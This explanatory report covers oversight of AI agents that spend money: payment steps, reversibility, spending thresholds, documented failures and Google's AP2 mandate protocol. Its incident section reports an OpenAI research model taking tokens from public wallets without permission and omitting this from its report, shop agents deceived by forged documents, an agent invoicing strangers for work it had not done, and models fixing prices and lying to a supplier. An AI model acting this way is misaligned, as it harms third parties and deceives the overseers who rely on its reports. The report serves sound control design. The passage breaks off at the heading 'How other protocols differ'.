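# Logging, reporting and approval thresholds for AI agents that handle money

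## What happens when an AI agent pays for something, and what can be watched?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. When it makes payments, it spends the money of its principal, the person or company for whom it acts. Many households have long paid their bills by standing order, which sends money to the same payee (the person or business that receives it) until someone cancels it. An agent, by contrast, makes decisions on the way to a goal its user has set, as Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick. For example, an agent instructed to keep an office stocked with printer paper may pay a different payee a different sum every month.

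A principal who wants to keep some control over an agent's payments can log, report or escalate them. Logging means keeping a record for later examination. Reporting means telling someone outside the transaction, such as a bank or an authority. Escalating means holding a payment until a person approves or refuses it. The right choice depends a good deal on how the payment works and whether the payer can get the money back.

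### One purchase, step by step

A shopper using ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched in November 2026 for its personal agents, called Dots, might ask for running shoes in size 42, under $120, to arrive by Friday. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. The shopper's instruction belongs to intent, where the agent has to turn the request into a series of tasks. The agent can already make mistakes here, for instance by searching in the wrong country's sizes.

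The agent then visits shops' websites, compares prices and delivery dates, chooses a seller and fills a basket. It may have fewer sellers to choose from than the shopper expects, because some block agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and United Airlines announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

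The shopper and then the card issuer (the bank or firm that provides the card) each authorise the payment. The shopper reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this token as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. The shop submits the token, and the issuer approves or declines the charge. Davidovic and Tourpe point to a tension at this stage between the fixed rules of payment systems and the probabilistic behaviour of AI. An issuer can establish that a token is valid and that the account has enough credit, but it has no rule for judging whether a purchase, such as a pair of shoes, will fit the shopper.

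Settlement follows, usually a day or more later for cards. The issuer sends the money to the shop's bank, and the charge appears on the shopper's statement. If the shoes are faulty, the shopper can ask the shop for a refund or open a dispute with the issuer.

Each step leaves a record somewhere, though seldom in the same place.

| Step | Record that arises | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The shopper's request and the conversation around it | The agent's provider |
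| Choice of seller | The agent's browsing history; visitor records | The agent's provider; each shop visited |
| Authorisation | The shopper's approval of items, total and card; the issuer's decision | The agent's provider; the issuer and the card network |
| Settlement | Account entries for the transfer | The issuer, the card network and the shop's bank |
| Refund or dispute | The return request; the dispute file | The shop; the issuer |

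Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists the information a market needs once software can start a payment: who authorised it, what mandate constrained it (some payment protocols now store a mandate as a signed digital record), which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct the action afterwards. No single party to the shoe purchase has all of this information. The issuer knows the amount and the shop but typically not the items, while the shop knows the items but not the request behind them. Only the agent's provider is likely to have any record of why the agent chose this shop, and the provider's own product may have made the mistake.

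### Which payments a payer can take back

Checking a payment afterwards may be enough if the payer can reverse it. Otherwise the check only records the loss, so the method of payment matters as much as the amount.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which can recover the money from the merchant's bank through the card network in what is called a chargeback. Paying through an agent need not remove this right. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that users keep their cards' existing protections for "eligible disputes". A defective item would normally qualify. A shopper who approved the wrong size has a weaker case, because the shop delivered what the approval record shows, and will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

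Some bank transfers are easier to reverse than others. With a direct debit, the payee pulls money from the payer's account, and the payer's bank can often return a debit that the payer never authorised. With a credit transfer, the payer sends the money. Once it arrives, which takes only seconds on instant payment systems, the payer's bank can usually do little more than ask for it back.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their deposit accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority. This definition clearly covers theft but is hard to apply to agents. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a consumer who gives an agent access to an account has authorised the payments it makes, and the regulation does not settle what happens when an agent breaks its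 instructions. An agent's mistaken payment could legally count as the consumer's own. Companies have less protection because the regulation does not cover their accounts.

Stablecoin payments are the hardest to recover. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain that aims to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The payer sends it directly to the payee and no bank can pull it back, so a refund depends in practice on the payee's willingness to send one. Regulation E's protections do not cover these payments either. Because the payer cannot reverse a payment, the right time to control it is beforehand. Klungness and colleagues note that developers can write limits on spending and on the pace of payments directly into the code.

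Reversibility also has a practical limit, because it helps only a payer who notices the error in time and thinks the sum worth pursuing. Few companies will dispute a $12 charge if the dispute takes an employee half an hour, so a small card payment may be final in practice even though the card rules allow a reversal. A company can absorb a $12 loss, but a $4,000 credit transfer to a stranger is harder to absorb, and checking it is useful only before the money leaves.

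### Logging, reporting and escalating

The three acts of oversight differ in who receives the information, when they receive it and what that costs.

A log stays with the principal or with the agent's provider. It is written as the agent acts, and storing one more entry costs almost nothing. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes the activity log that Meta's agent, Muse, keeps of its actions and permissions. A log prevents no loss by itself. Somebody has to read it, and how much it helps depends on whether they do so while the money is still recoverable. A message to the principal after each payment ("your agent has spent $12") is best thought of as a promptly delivered log entry, since it shortens the time to discovery but does not hold up the payment.

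A report goes to someone outside the transaction. The details an issuer receives in order to approve a card payment, such as the amount and the merchant, don't count as a report. A company makes a report when it tells its bank that someone seems to have taken control of its agent, and a bank makes one when it tells an authority that it suspects a crime. Most reports come after the payment. They take more work than log entries because somebody has to prepare them and somebody else has to read them, and they disclose the principal's affairs to a third party. But the recipient may be able to do things the principal cannot, such as freeze an account or connect one company's odd payment with fifty others.

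Escalation is the only one of the three that can stop an irreversible payment, because it puts the information before a person who can still refuse. It is also the most burdensome, since it takes the approver's time, delays the purchase, and uses up attention that may run short when requests are frequent and nearly all harmless (alert fatigue). The approval in ChatGPT Wallet combines escalation with logging, because each approval also records what the user allowed.

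### How far agents spend money in late 2026

The best-known consumer products refer every purchase to the user. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check each time. Muse can keep comparing goods after the user closes the app, but it needs separate approval at checkout for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. One of its payment routes then uses a virtual card limited to the approved purchase, so the agent could not use that card for anything else.

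According to Constantin, OpenAI expects this to change, with users handing purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods of time. Shoppers may be reluctant. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents would outsource shopping to an agent, even one that understood their taste, and 72% would not share their card details.

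Agents still mediate only about 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value, according to an estimate that Mastercard cited in July 2026 (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). These figures imply that the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, described the business as "very small". Earlier, in September, his view was that consumers were using AI to shop but not yet giving agents control of payment, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

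Much larger counts are reported for stablecoins, but they are suspect. The x402 protocol, which settles a stablecoin payment each time a program buys data or computing, has recorded hundreds of millions of settlements. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, measured those payments on the Base blockchain and concluded that the count cannot serve as evidence of adoption. An interested party can manufacture settlements almost for free, because an intermediary covers the network fees, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a payment.

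Companies may start using AI agents to make payments before shoppers do. Visa expects business payments, particularly automatic invoice payment, to be among the first uses to gain real commercial traction. Approving every payment also becomes hard to sustain when an agent works for a business, so the following sections use a company as their running example.

### An example company

The company and its figures are fictitious. Its purchasing agent makes 2,000 payments a month, or about 95 each working day. Most are tiny, such as fees for data or office supplies, and a few are large supplier invoices. One payment in a hundred is wrong, meaning it goes to the wrong payee, is for the wrong amount, or buys something the company would have refused. For simplicity, the error rate is the same for payments of every size, and a wrong payment puts its whole amount at risk.

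| Payments a month | Average amount | Total spent | Wrong payments a month | Money in wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | $12 | $21,600 | 18 | $216 |
| 180 | $300 | $54,000 | 1.8 | $540 |
| 20 | $4,000 | $80,000 | 0.2 | $800 |
| 2,000 in all | $77.80 | $155,600 | 20 | $1,556 |

The smallest payments account for 90% of the errors but about 14% of the money involved in those errors. A large payment goes wrong once every five months on average, but that error costs as much as 333 small ones. In a real company, the error rate is unlikely to be the same for all payment sizes, because a fraudster has more reason to forge a $4,000 invoice than a $12 one.

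### Kinds of threshold

A company that cannot check everything needs thresholds, levels above which the agent must report or escalate. The simplest threshold applies to the amount of each payment. If the 20 large invoices are the only payments over $1,000, a $1,000 threshold means a person sees 1% of the payments, which make up just over half the money.

It also fails to stop small payments that add up to a large sum. If the agent falls into a loop and buys the same $12 data file 300 times, the company loses $3,600, though no single payment comes near $1,000. A cumulative threshold limits the total over a period. With a limit of $1,500 per payee per week, the agent would have to stop and ask at the 126th purchase. A cumulative threshold also catches a $4,000 order that the agent, or someone manipulating it, splits into ten payments of $400.

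A frequency threshold limits the number of payments rather than the amount spent. A limit of 20 payments an hour to any one payee would stop the same loop after $240, provided the purchases come quickly. It would not stop an agent that buys one file an hour around the clock, but the weekly limit of $1,500 would stop that agent on the sixth day.

Some thresholds don't depend on the size of the payment. A new-payee rule, for example, holds a company's first payment to any recipient. This helps catch forged invoices from invented suppliers, but not overpayments to suppliers the company has paid before. The rule works poorly for an agent whose job is to find new sellers.

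A risk score combines features such as the amount, the hour, the payee and the recent pattern of payments into one number, and the payment waits if the number is too high. Scores can catch combinations that no single limit would, but they are harder to explain to the person who has to approve the payment, and they depend on what the software treats as normal. Payments by agents are hard to score. OpenAI warns that merchants' fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents and decline or cancel them. Pogorelec describes how these false positives can arise when a retailer that tuned its defences to keep out automated checkout has to distinguish the bots it wants from the bots it doesn't.

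## What has gone wrong when AI agents handled money?

Documented mistakes by AI agents with money range from a $31 grocery order to a $250,000 transfer. Some agents misread or overstepped their instructions, and some sent money to the wrong place or in the wrong amount. Others fell for manipulation, made poor purchases within their limits, or ran up small charges until the total was large. A few cheated other people to benefit their principals, which spending limits don't prevent.

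A company cannot use these cases to estimate how often its agent will fail. Successful payments rarely make the news, and a company that loses money through its agent has little reason to announce it. The AI evaluator METR chose some entries in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* because they were the most interesting. Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments, where the sums are small and the testers are often trying to make the agent fail. The cases are still useful for working out how a payment goes wrong and which checks would have stopped it.

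### Experiments with AI shopkeepers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, lets AI agents run businesses, some simulated and some real. It built the equipment for Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of the Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, but it lost money. Anthropic reported in June that the steepest loss came when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

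For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Claudius still had to buy everything through a person because it had no access to a payment interface, so the better results don't show how it would have done with its own card. The shops were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales.

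Simulations allow longer tests. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), several models ran a simulated vending machine, and each had runs that derailed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year with suppliers who may try to cheat it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was finishing the year with an average of $15,515. These tests involve no real money, though, and the models may detect that. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation.

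Current models have done worse with real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses they had devised themselves. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they lost $2,742 of their $15,000 and made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing.

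Much of that loss is probably ordinary start-up spending. The businesses opened on a Monday and the test ended that Thursday, and a person on the same timetable might well have lost money too.

### Instructions misread or exceeded

In 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, but it placed an order for $31.43 instead. This happened despite a safety protocol, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. The agent bought a dozen eggs, according to the headline of The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

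No sensible approval threshold would be low enough to stop a $31 payment. Requiring the user to approve every purchase would stop it, but only if the agent cannot bypass the requirement. If the agent has to recognise that it is about to buy something and then ask for approval, the misunderstanding that leads to the purchase can also lead it not to ask. The security check in ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent's judgment.

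The user's bank could not have helped either, because it does not see what the user asked the agent to do. Panellists discussed this gap at a banking conference, as reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each party saw, but the record is mainly useful in a dispute, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains.

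In another case, an AI model spent somebody else's tokens. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network. This required paying fees in test tokens, but the model had no tokens and no permission to spend any. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that, after failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (sets of words that work as passwords) were public. It found a wallet with enough tokens, used them to pay the fees and finished the task.

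The tokens had almost no cash value, so the loss was trivial. But no threshold on OpenAI's accounts could have caught the payment, because the money came from an account that OpenAI did not control. The model also left the spending out of its final report, so a principal who relied on that report would not have learned of it. The internal logs contained the model's deliberations about whether it had permission, and OpenAI found them in an audit on September 25, three months later.

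### The wrong amount or the wrong account

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. If the bot paid in cryptocurrency, as trading bots often do, the transfer probably could not be reversed.

Amount thresholds work best against this sort of error because the mistake makes the payment unusually large. A threshold of either $1,000 or $100,000 would have stopped the bot's transfer. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the example company's agent pays $120 for a $12 data file, the payment is ten times too large but still far below $1,000. Comparing it with earlier payments to the same supplier would catch the error.

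Claudius took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time it told customers to pay an account that it had made up. Spending limits and new-payee rules would not have helped, because they apply to outgoing money. The shop could have found the error by comparing its sales with the payments it received, or prevented it by not letting the model supply the account details. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool that created payment links so that it could collect the money before ordering goods. The links also prevent this kind of error, because the model no longer has to supply an account name.

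### Manipulation by customers and suppliers

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test Claudius for three weeks. Nearly 70 of them negotiated with it over Slack, according to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished. They used an invented company rule to persuade it to drop all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

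According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025), the agent, Claudius, started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase by itself. It is unclear how it bought a games console that costs several hundred dollars despite this limit. The limit hardly mattered for the rest of the stock, because Claudius bought the snacks properly, at normal prices, and lost money by giving them away. Catching this loss required a rule about sales rather than payments, such as one that put any sale below cost on hold.

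Anthropic's second version added a supervisor, an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. The journalists produced forged board papers that suspended its authority, and both agents accepted them. Anthropic found that Seymour Cash had also been lenient in the company's own offices, where it authorised requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes Seymour Cash's weaknesses partly to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius. An agent that approves another agent's payments may be deceived by the same false claims.

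The newsroom test was harsher than normal trading. The testers had been invited to cause trouble, and an Anthropic manager told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the one Claude's users get. But a criminal who can make thousands of dollars from a forged invoice has more reason to persist than a journalist trying to get free snacks. An attacker also may not need to talk to the agent. They could use prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, to turn it against its user.

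Agents have lost more money to fraud in simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, the model it replaced, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership" a supplier talked it into. Andon Labs judged Opus 4.8 to be better behaved than its predecessors, so an upgrade can make an agent both more honest and easier to cheat. A company that relaxed its thresholds because one model did well would need to test them again with the next.

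A rule requiring approval for new payees would have let someone refuse the first payment to the fraudulent wholesaler. It would probably have missed the membership if the agent had already bought goods from the same supplier. A $1,000 threshold would have caught the membership if the agent paid all at once, and a cumulative threshold would have caught it if the agent paid in instalments.

### Poor bargains within the limit

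Agents also waste money without breaking any rule. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Business Today (2026) also reports a delivery of 3,000 disposable gloves.

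The café started with a budget of more than $21,000 (UNB, *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*). Less than $5,000 was left when Daily Sabah published *Meet Mona* (2026), despite more than $5,700 in sales. Much of the money went on setting up the café, so the eggs and gloves explain only a small part of the decline.

The same caution applies to Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that the founders signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), but its costs included rent that the founders, not Luna, had agreed to.

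Overpaying may cost a company more than placing bad orders. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. If the example company's agent overpays by only 5% on everything it buys, it wastes about $7,400 of the $155,600 it spends each month, nearly five times the company's $1,556 in wrong payments. Each payment goes to a real supplier for something the company wants, so an approver who doesn't know the market price will let it through.

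Even a complete log of payments would not show the profit lost when an agent fails to make a sale. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

A spending limit can work as intended and still leave the agent to judge what is worth buying. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded goods on behalf of Anthropic's staff. One was allowed to spend up to $5 on a present for itself and bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The purchase harmed nobody, but a purchasing agent with a $1,000 limit would be just as free to choose what to spend it on.

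In Project Vend, when Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering product requests, its quotes became higher and more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes. A company could require two quotes for anything over $100, or compare unit prices in the log once a month.

### Many small charges

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on transactions. Running them cost about $2,800 in computing fees, or about $400 per model, which was more than the $300 each had to invest.

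A rule that covered only the agents' purchases would have applied to about a ninth of the money spent. The rest built up over many calls to the models, which normally cost very little each, so a threshold on single payments would not have helped. The example company should therefore count its agent's computing and data fees towards a cumulative threshold, even if they are billed separately.

Spending more on computing does not reliably improve decisions either. Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much billable reasoning text at its highest reasoning setting as at a lower one, but it earned less in the vending simulation. Andon Labs suspects that the extra text filled the model's working memory, which had to be condensed more often, and that the model lost more information as a result.

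### Failures that no spending limit can catch

Some failures happen before any money moves. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract worth about $260. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. To catch such promises, a company has to make its agents escalate contracts as well as payments.

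In other cases, the agent tries to bring in money for its principal. One of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. A threshold on outgoing payments would not have flagged them, but one on outgoing invoices could have.

Price-fixing is harder to spot because a company that checks only its bank balance would see good results. In a simulation covered by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and began to coordinate their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in another set of simulations.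 The model also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. A company would have had to read the agents' messages to find out what they were doing.

### The example company's rules applied to these cases

The table applies the thresholds from the previous section to seven of the cases, as if each had happened at the example company. The log column assumes that somebody reads the log.

| Case | Log | Over $1,000 per payment | First payment to a new payee | Over $1,500 per payee per week |
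|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries bought without permission, $31.43 | Yes, after the purchase | No | Only if the shop was new | No |
| Mistaken tip, $250,000 | Yes, but too late if the payment was final | Yes | Only if the recipient was new | Yes |
| Fraudulent membership, over $9,000 | Yes, after the payment | Yes, unless the agent paid in instalments | Only if the supplier was new | Yes, unless spread over many weeks |
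| Stock given away in the newsroom | Yes, from the price changes | No | No | No |
| 3,000 gloves | Yes, by comparison with the stock | Probably not | Only if the supplier was new | Probably not |
| Computing fees, about $400 per agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price-fixing | Only if it includes messages | No | No | No |

The computing fees stay under the weekly limit because that limit, $1,500, is five times the amount each agent had available to invest. With a $300 limit and steady spending, the agents would have had to stop and ask for approval after about 54 hours.

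## What do agent payment protocols record, and when do they bring a person in?

An agent payment protocol sets rules for the messages that an agent, a shop and the companies handling the money send each other during a purchase. Card systems are designed for a person pressing the "buy" button, so they lack a record of the user's instructions to an agent. Some protocols add this record as a signed mandate, which a shop or card company can compare with the purchase before any money moves.

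Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since published version 0.2. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that it gave up ownership so that the protocol would not depend on any one platform. The new owner, the FIDO Alliance, is an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords. It is developing its payment specifications in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

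### Who does what in AP2

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. One company may play several of them, and card networks and issuers take part as well.

| Role | Job | Can an AI model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and carries out the purchase | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent | No |
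| Credential provider | Looks after the user's cards or accounts and releases a payment token | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant | Sets the price, supplies the goods and checks that the agent may buy them | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that it belongs to this purchase | Yes, except for the checks |

The trusted surface might be a screen in a banking app, or a part of the agent's own app that no AI model controls. The checks have to run in fixed program code, so that a persuasive message cannot change their outcome. In Anthropic's shop, by contrast, one AI model approved the requests of another.

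The protocol uses two mandates. A checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate gives the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. These recipients therefore don't need to know what the user bought.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, such as a pair of shoes for no more than $200. A closed mandate covers a specific basket at a specific price. A user who is present at the checkout sees the basket and approves the closed mandates. A user who wants the agent to buy something later approves open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones once it has found a suitable offer. Whoever checks the purchase then receives both the open and closed mandates and compares them.

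### A $199 pair of shoes

The specification's sample data describe the purchase of a gold "SuperShoe" sneaker in a women's size 9. The agent must first restate what it understands the user to want. It drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of this shoe from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. The user reads both on the trusted surface and confirms them with a fingerprint or a similar check. The mandates expire an hour later.

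The agent then fills a basket at the shop, which returns a signed checkout with the item, the price of $199 and the returns policy. Thirteen seconds after the timestamp on the user's mandates, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199. The credential provider checks that the amount is within the limit and the payee is on the list, then releases a payment token. Six seconds later the agent signs the closed checkout mandate and sends it to the shop with the token. The shop checks that the basket contains what the user allowed, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.

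That last check relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a document. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout. If someone changes the price or swaps the shoes, the checkout's hash no longer matches the one in the mandates.

The purchase ends with two receipts, one from the shop with an order number and one from the processor with a payment number. A refusal also produces a receipt, with an error code instead of an order number. Refusal receipts are worth keeping because a manipulated agent may try several purchases before one succeeds.

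### The limits a user can set

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints that a closed payment mandate has to meet. One of these, the amount range, applies to each payment, as the example company's $1,000 threshold does. The $200 maximum in the shoe purchase would be low for some existing agents. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, cites Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200.

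A list of allowed payees is stricter than a new-payee rule because it blocks every payee the user has not named. A recurrence constraint lets the agent use a mandate repeatedly, for example once a month for a year. Its shortest fixed interval is a day, so the example company could not use it to directly set a limit of 20 payments an hour. Mandates can also have an expiry time, and the specification recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish an autonomous task.

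The budget is AP2's cumulative threshold. Suppose a user allows $200 per purchase and $1,000 in all. After five purchases at $199, the agent has spent $995, and a sixth would take it over the budget. The sixth payment is still within the per-purchase amount range, so the checker can refuse it only by keeping a running total of what the agent has spent under that mandate. A shop cannot do this if the agent also buys elsewhere, so the credential provider or the card network has to keep the total.

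FARIGATE, a product that verifies AP2 mandates for agent platforms, records budgets and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't enforce them yet. Enforcement is on its roadmap. Until then, purchases beyond those limits would go through unless someone else kept count.

A spending total can also be wrong when a user allows two payment methods from different providers. Each provider sees only its own payments, and AP2 doesn't specify a way for them to combine their totals. An agent with a $1,000 budget might then spend $1,000 through each provider.

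The budget also has no time period, such as a week, built into it. To allow $1,500 per payee per week, the example company would need a separate mandate for each payee, with a $1,500 budget and an expiry date seven days away. That would stop the loop of $12 purchases, but with 40 regular suppliers, someone would have to approve 40 mandates a week.

### Cents or dollars?

The examples in the specification are inconsistent about currency units. The amount range must be in whole cents, and the shoe mandate follows this rule, where 20000 means $200. But the example next to the rule gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number and makes sense only in dollars. The definition of a budget states no unit, and its example is 1000.00.

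The shoe purchase has the same problem. The readable version of the shop's checkout gives the price as 199.0, while the encoded version gives it as 19900. This is probably a copying error, and the closed payment mandate correctly gives 19900. But developers often copy examples, and a wrong guess here would make a limit 100 times too high or too low.

One of the two possible mistakes would be harder to notice. If software reads a dollar limit as cents, $1,000 becomes $10, and the company will find out quickly because its agent can hardly buy anything. If it reads cents as dollars, $1,000 becomes $100,000, and every normal payment still goes through, as would the fraudulent $9,000 membership from Andon Labs' simulation. A company can catch either error before relying on the limit by attempting one test payment just below the intended limit and another just above it.

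### When the user has to come back

A user who approves an open mandate may hear nothing more until the goods arrive. But if the shop or credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets a constraint, it returns the error "unresolved_constraint". The user can then return to review the final basket and decide whether to buy it.

Any constraint that the checker doesn't recognise has the same effect, because the checker has to treat it as failed. Developers may add their own constraints to AP2, such as a weekly limit per payee. If the example company added one before its credential provider supported it, the agent could ask for approval about 95 times a day.

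A purchase over the limit seems to be handled differently. The error "invalid_mandate" applies when a mandate does not approve the requested action, and it ends the attempt. On the most natural reading, shoes that cost $201, a dollar over the limit, would produce this error without anyone consulting the user. But "unresolved_constraint" also covers a checker that is "unable to verify" that the purchase conforms, so one shop might refuse the purchase while another asks the user to decide.

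An amount range is a cap rather than an escalation threshold, although a developer can build escalation on top of it. An agent with a $200 limit cannot sign a valid mandate for $201, so it can buy the shoes at that price only with a new approval from the user. An agent that failed to ask, as OpenAI's Operator did with the groceries, could not complete the purchase.

A shop can also interrupt the purchase to require confirmation if the request is too vague to match to a product. The issuer, the credential provider or the shop can demand an extra identity check, the kind that already sends online shoppers to their banking app.

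### How well the design contains a bad agent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. They use the mandate to limit what a bad choice can cost, rather than trying to make the agent choose well. For the shoes, the limit is $200, at one shop, within an hour. In the previous section's cases, a limit on quantity could have stopped the order for 3,000 gloves, but a supplier could still have overcharged for gloves the café needed.

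The limit protects the user only if the mandate they approved sets it correctly, and the agent drafts that mandate. An agent under an attacker's control could propose a maximum of $2,000 instead of $200. The trusted surface would show the higher figure, but the user would have to notice it before approving the mandate.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on who holds the signing key. In the sample data, the key used to sign the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider rather than the user. The provider shows the user a screen, obtains consent and then signs. AP2 allows this as long as the agent itself cannot access the key. Alternatively, the user can sign with a key linked to a credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. The user's own signature would be stronger evidence if the user and the provider later disagreed about what the user approved.

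A manipulated agent might also use one open mandate for several purchases. If the mandate lists five shops, the agent could order a $199 pair from each and spend $995 under a $200 limit. The specification forbids this, but it relies mainly on the agent's own software to comply. It assigns the task to the software's "non-deterministic portion", presumably by mistake, since elsewhere it suggests fixed code for the job. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the extra purchases but don't have to, and unless one of them does, the agent could exceed the limit.

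Separate mandates raise a similar problem, because AP2 has no total across them. Ten mandates of $200 allow $2,000, even if each looked small when the user approved it. Dakota, whose software controls payments from stablecoin wallets, had a related problem with its own mandates. Its customers used to change a limit by cancelling the mandate and creating another, and the new mandate "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Dakota now lets them amend the existing mandate. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. A new mandate would have given it the full $20,000.

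The mandates record the user's conditions and the final basket, but not why the agent chose one offer over another. They have no field for the alternatives the agent considered or the web page that influenced its choice. If a planted review steered the agent to an inferior pair of shoes at an approved shop, the mandates and receipts would show nothing wrong. The company would have to find the explanation in the agent's log.

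AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. In a dispute, someone has to collect the checkout mandate and its receipt from the shop or the agent, and the payment mandate and its receipt from the agent or the card side. If the shop and the agent's provider have both deleted the checkout, nobody can recover the basket's contents from the hash in the payment mandate, which can only confirm that a document is the original.

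### How other protocols differ

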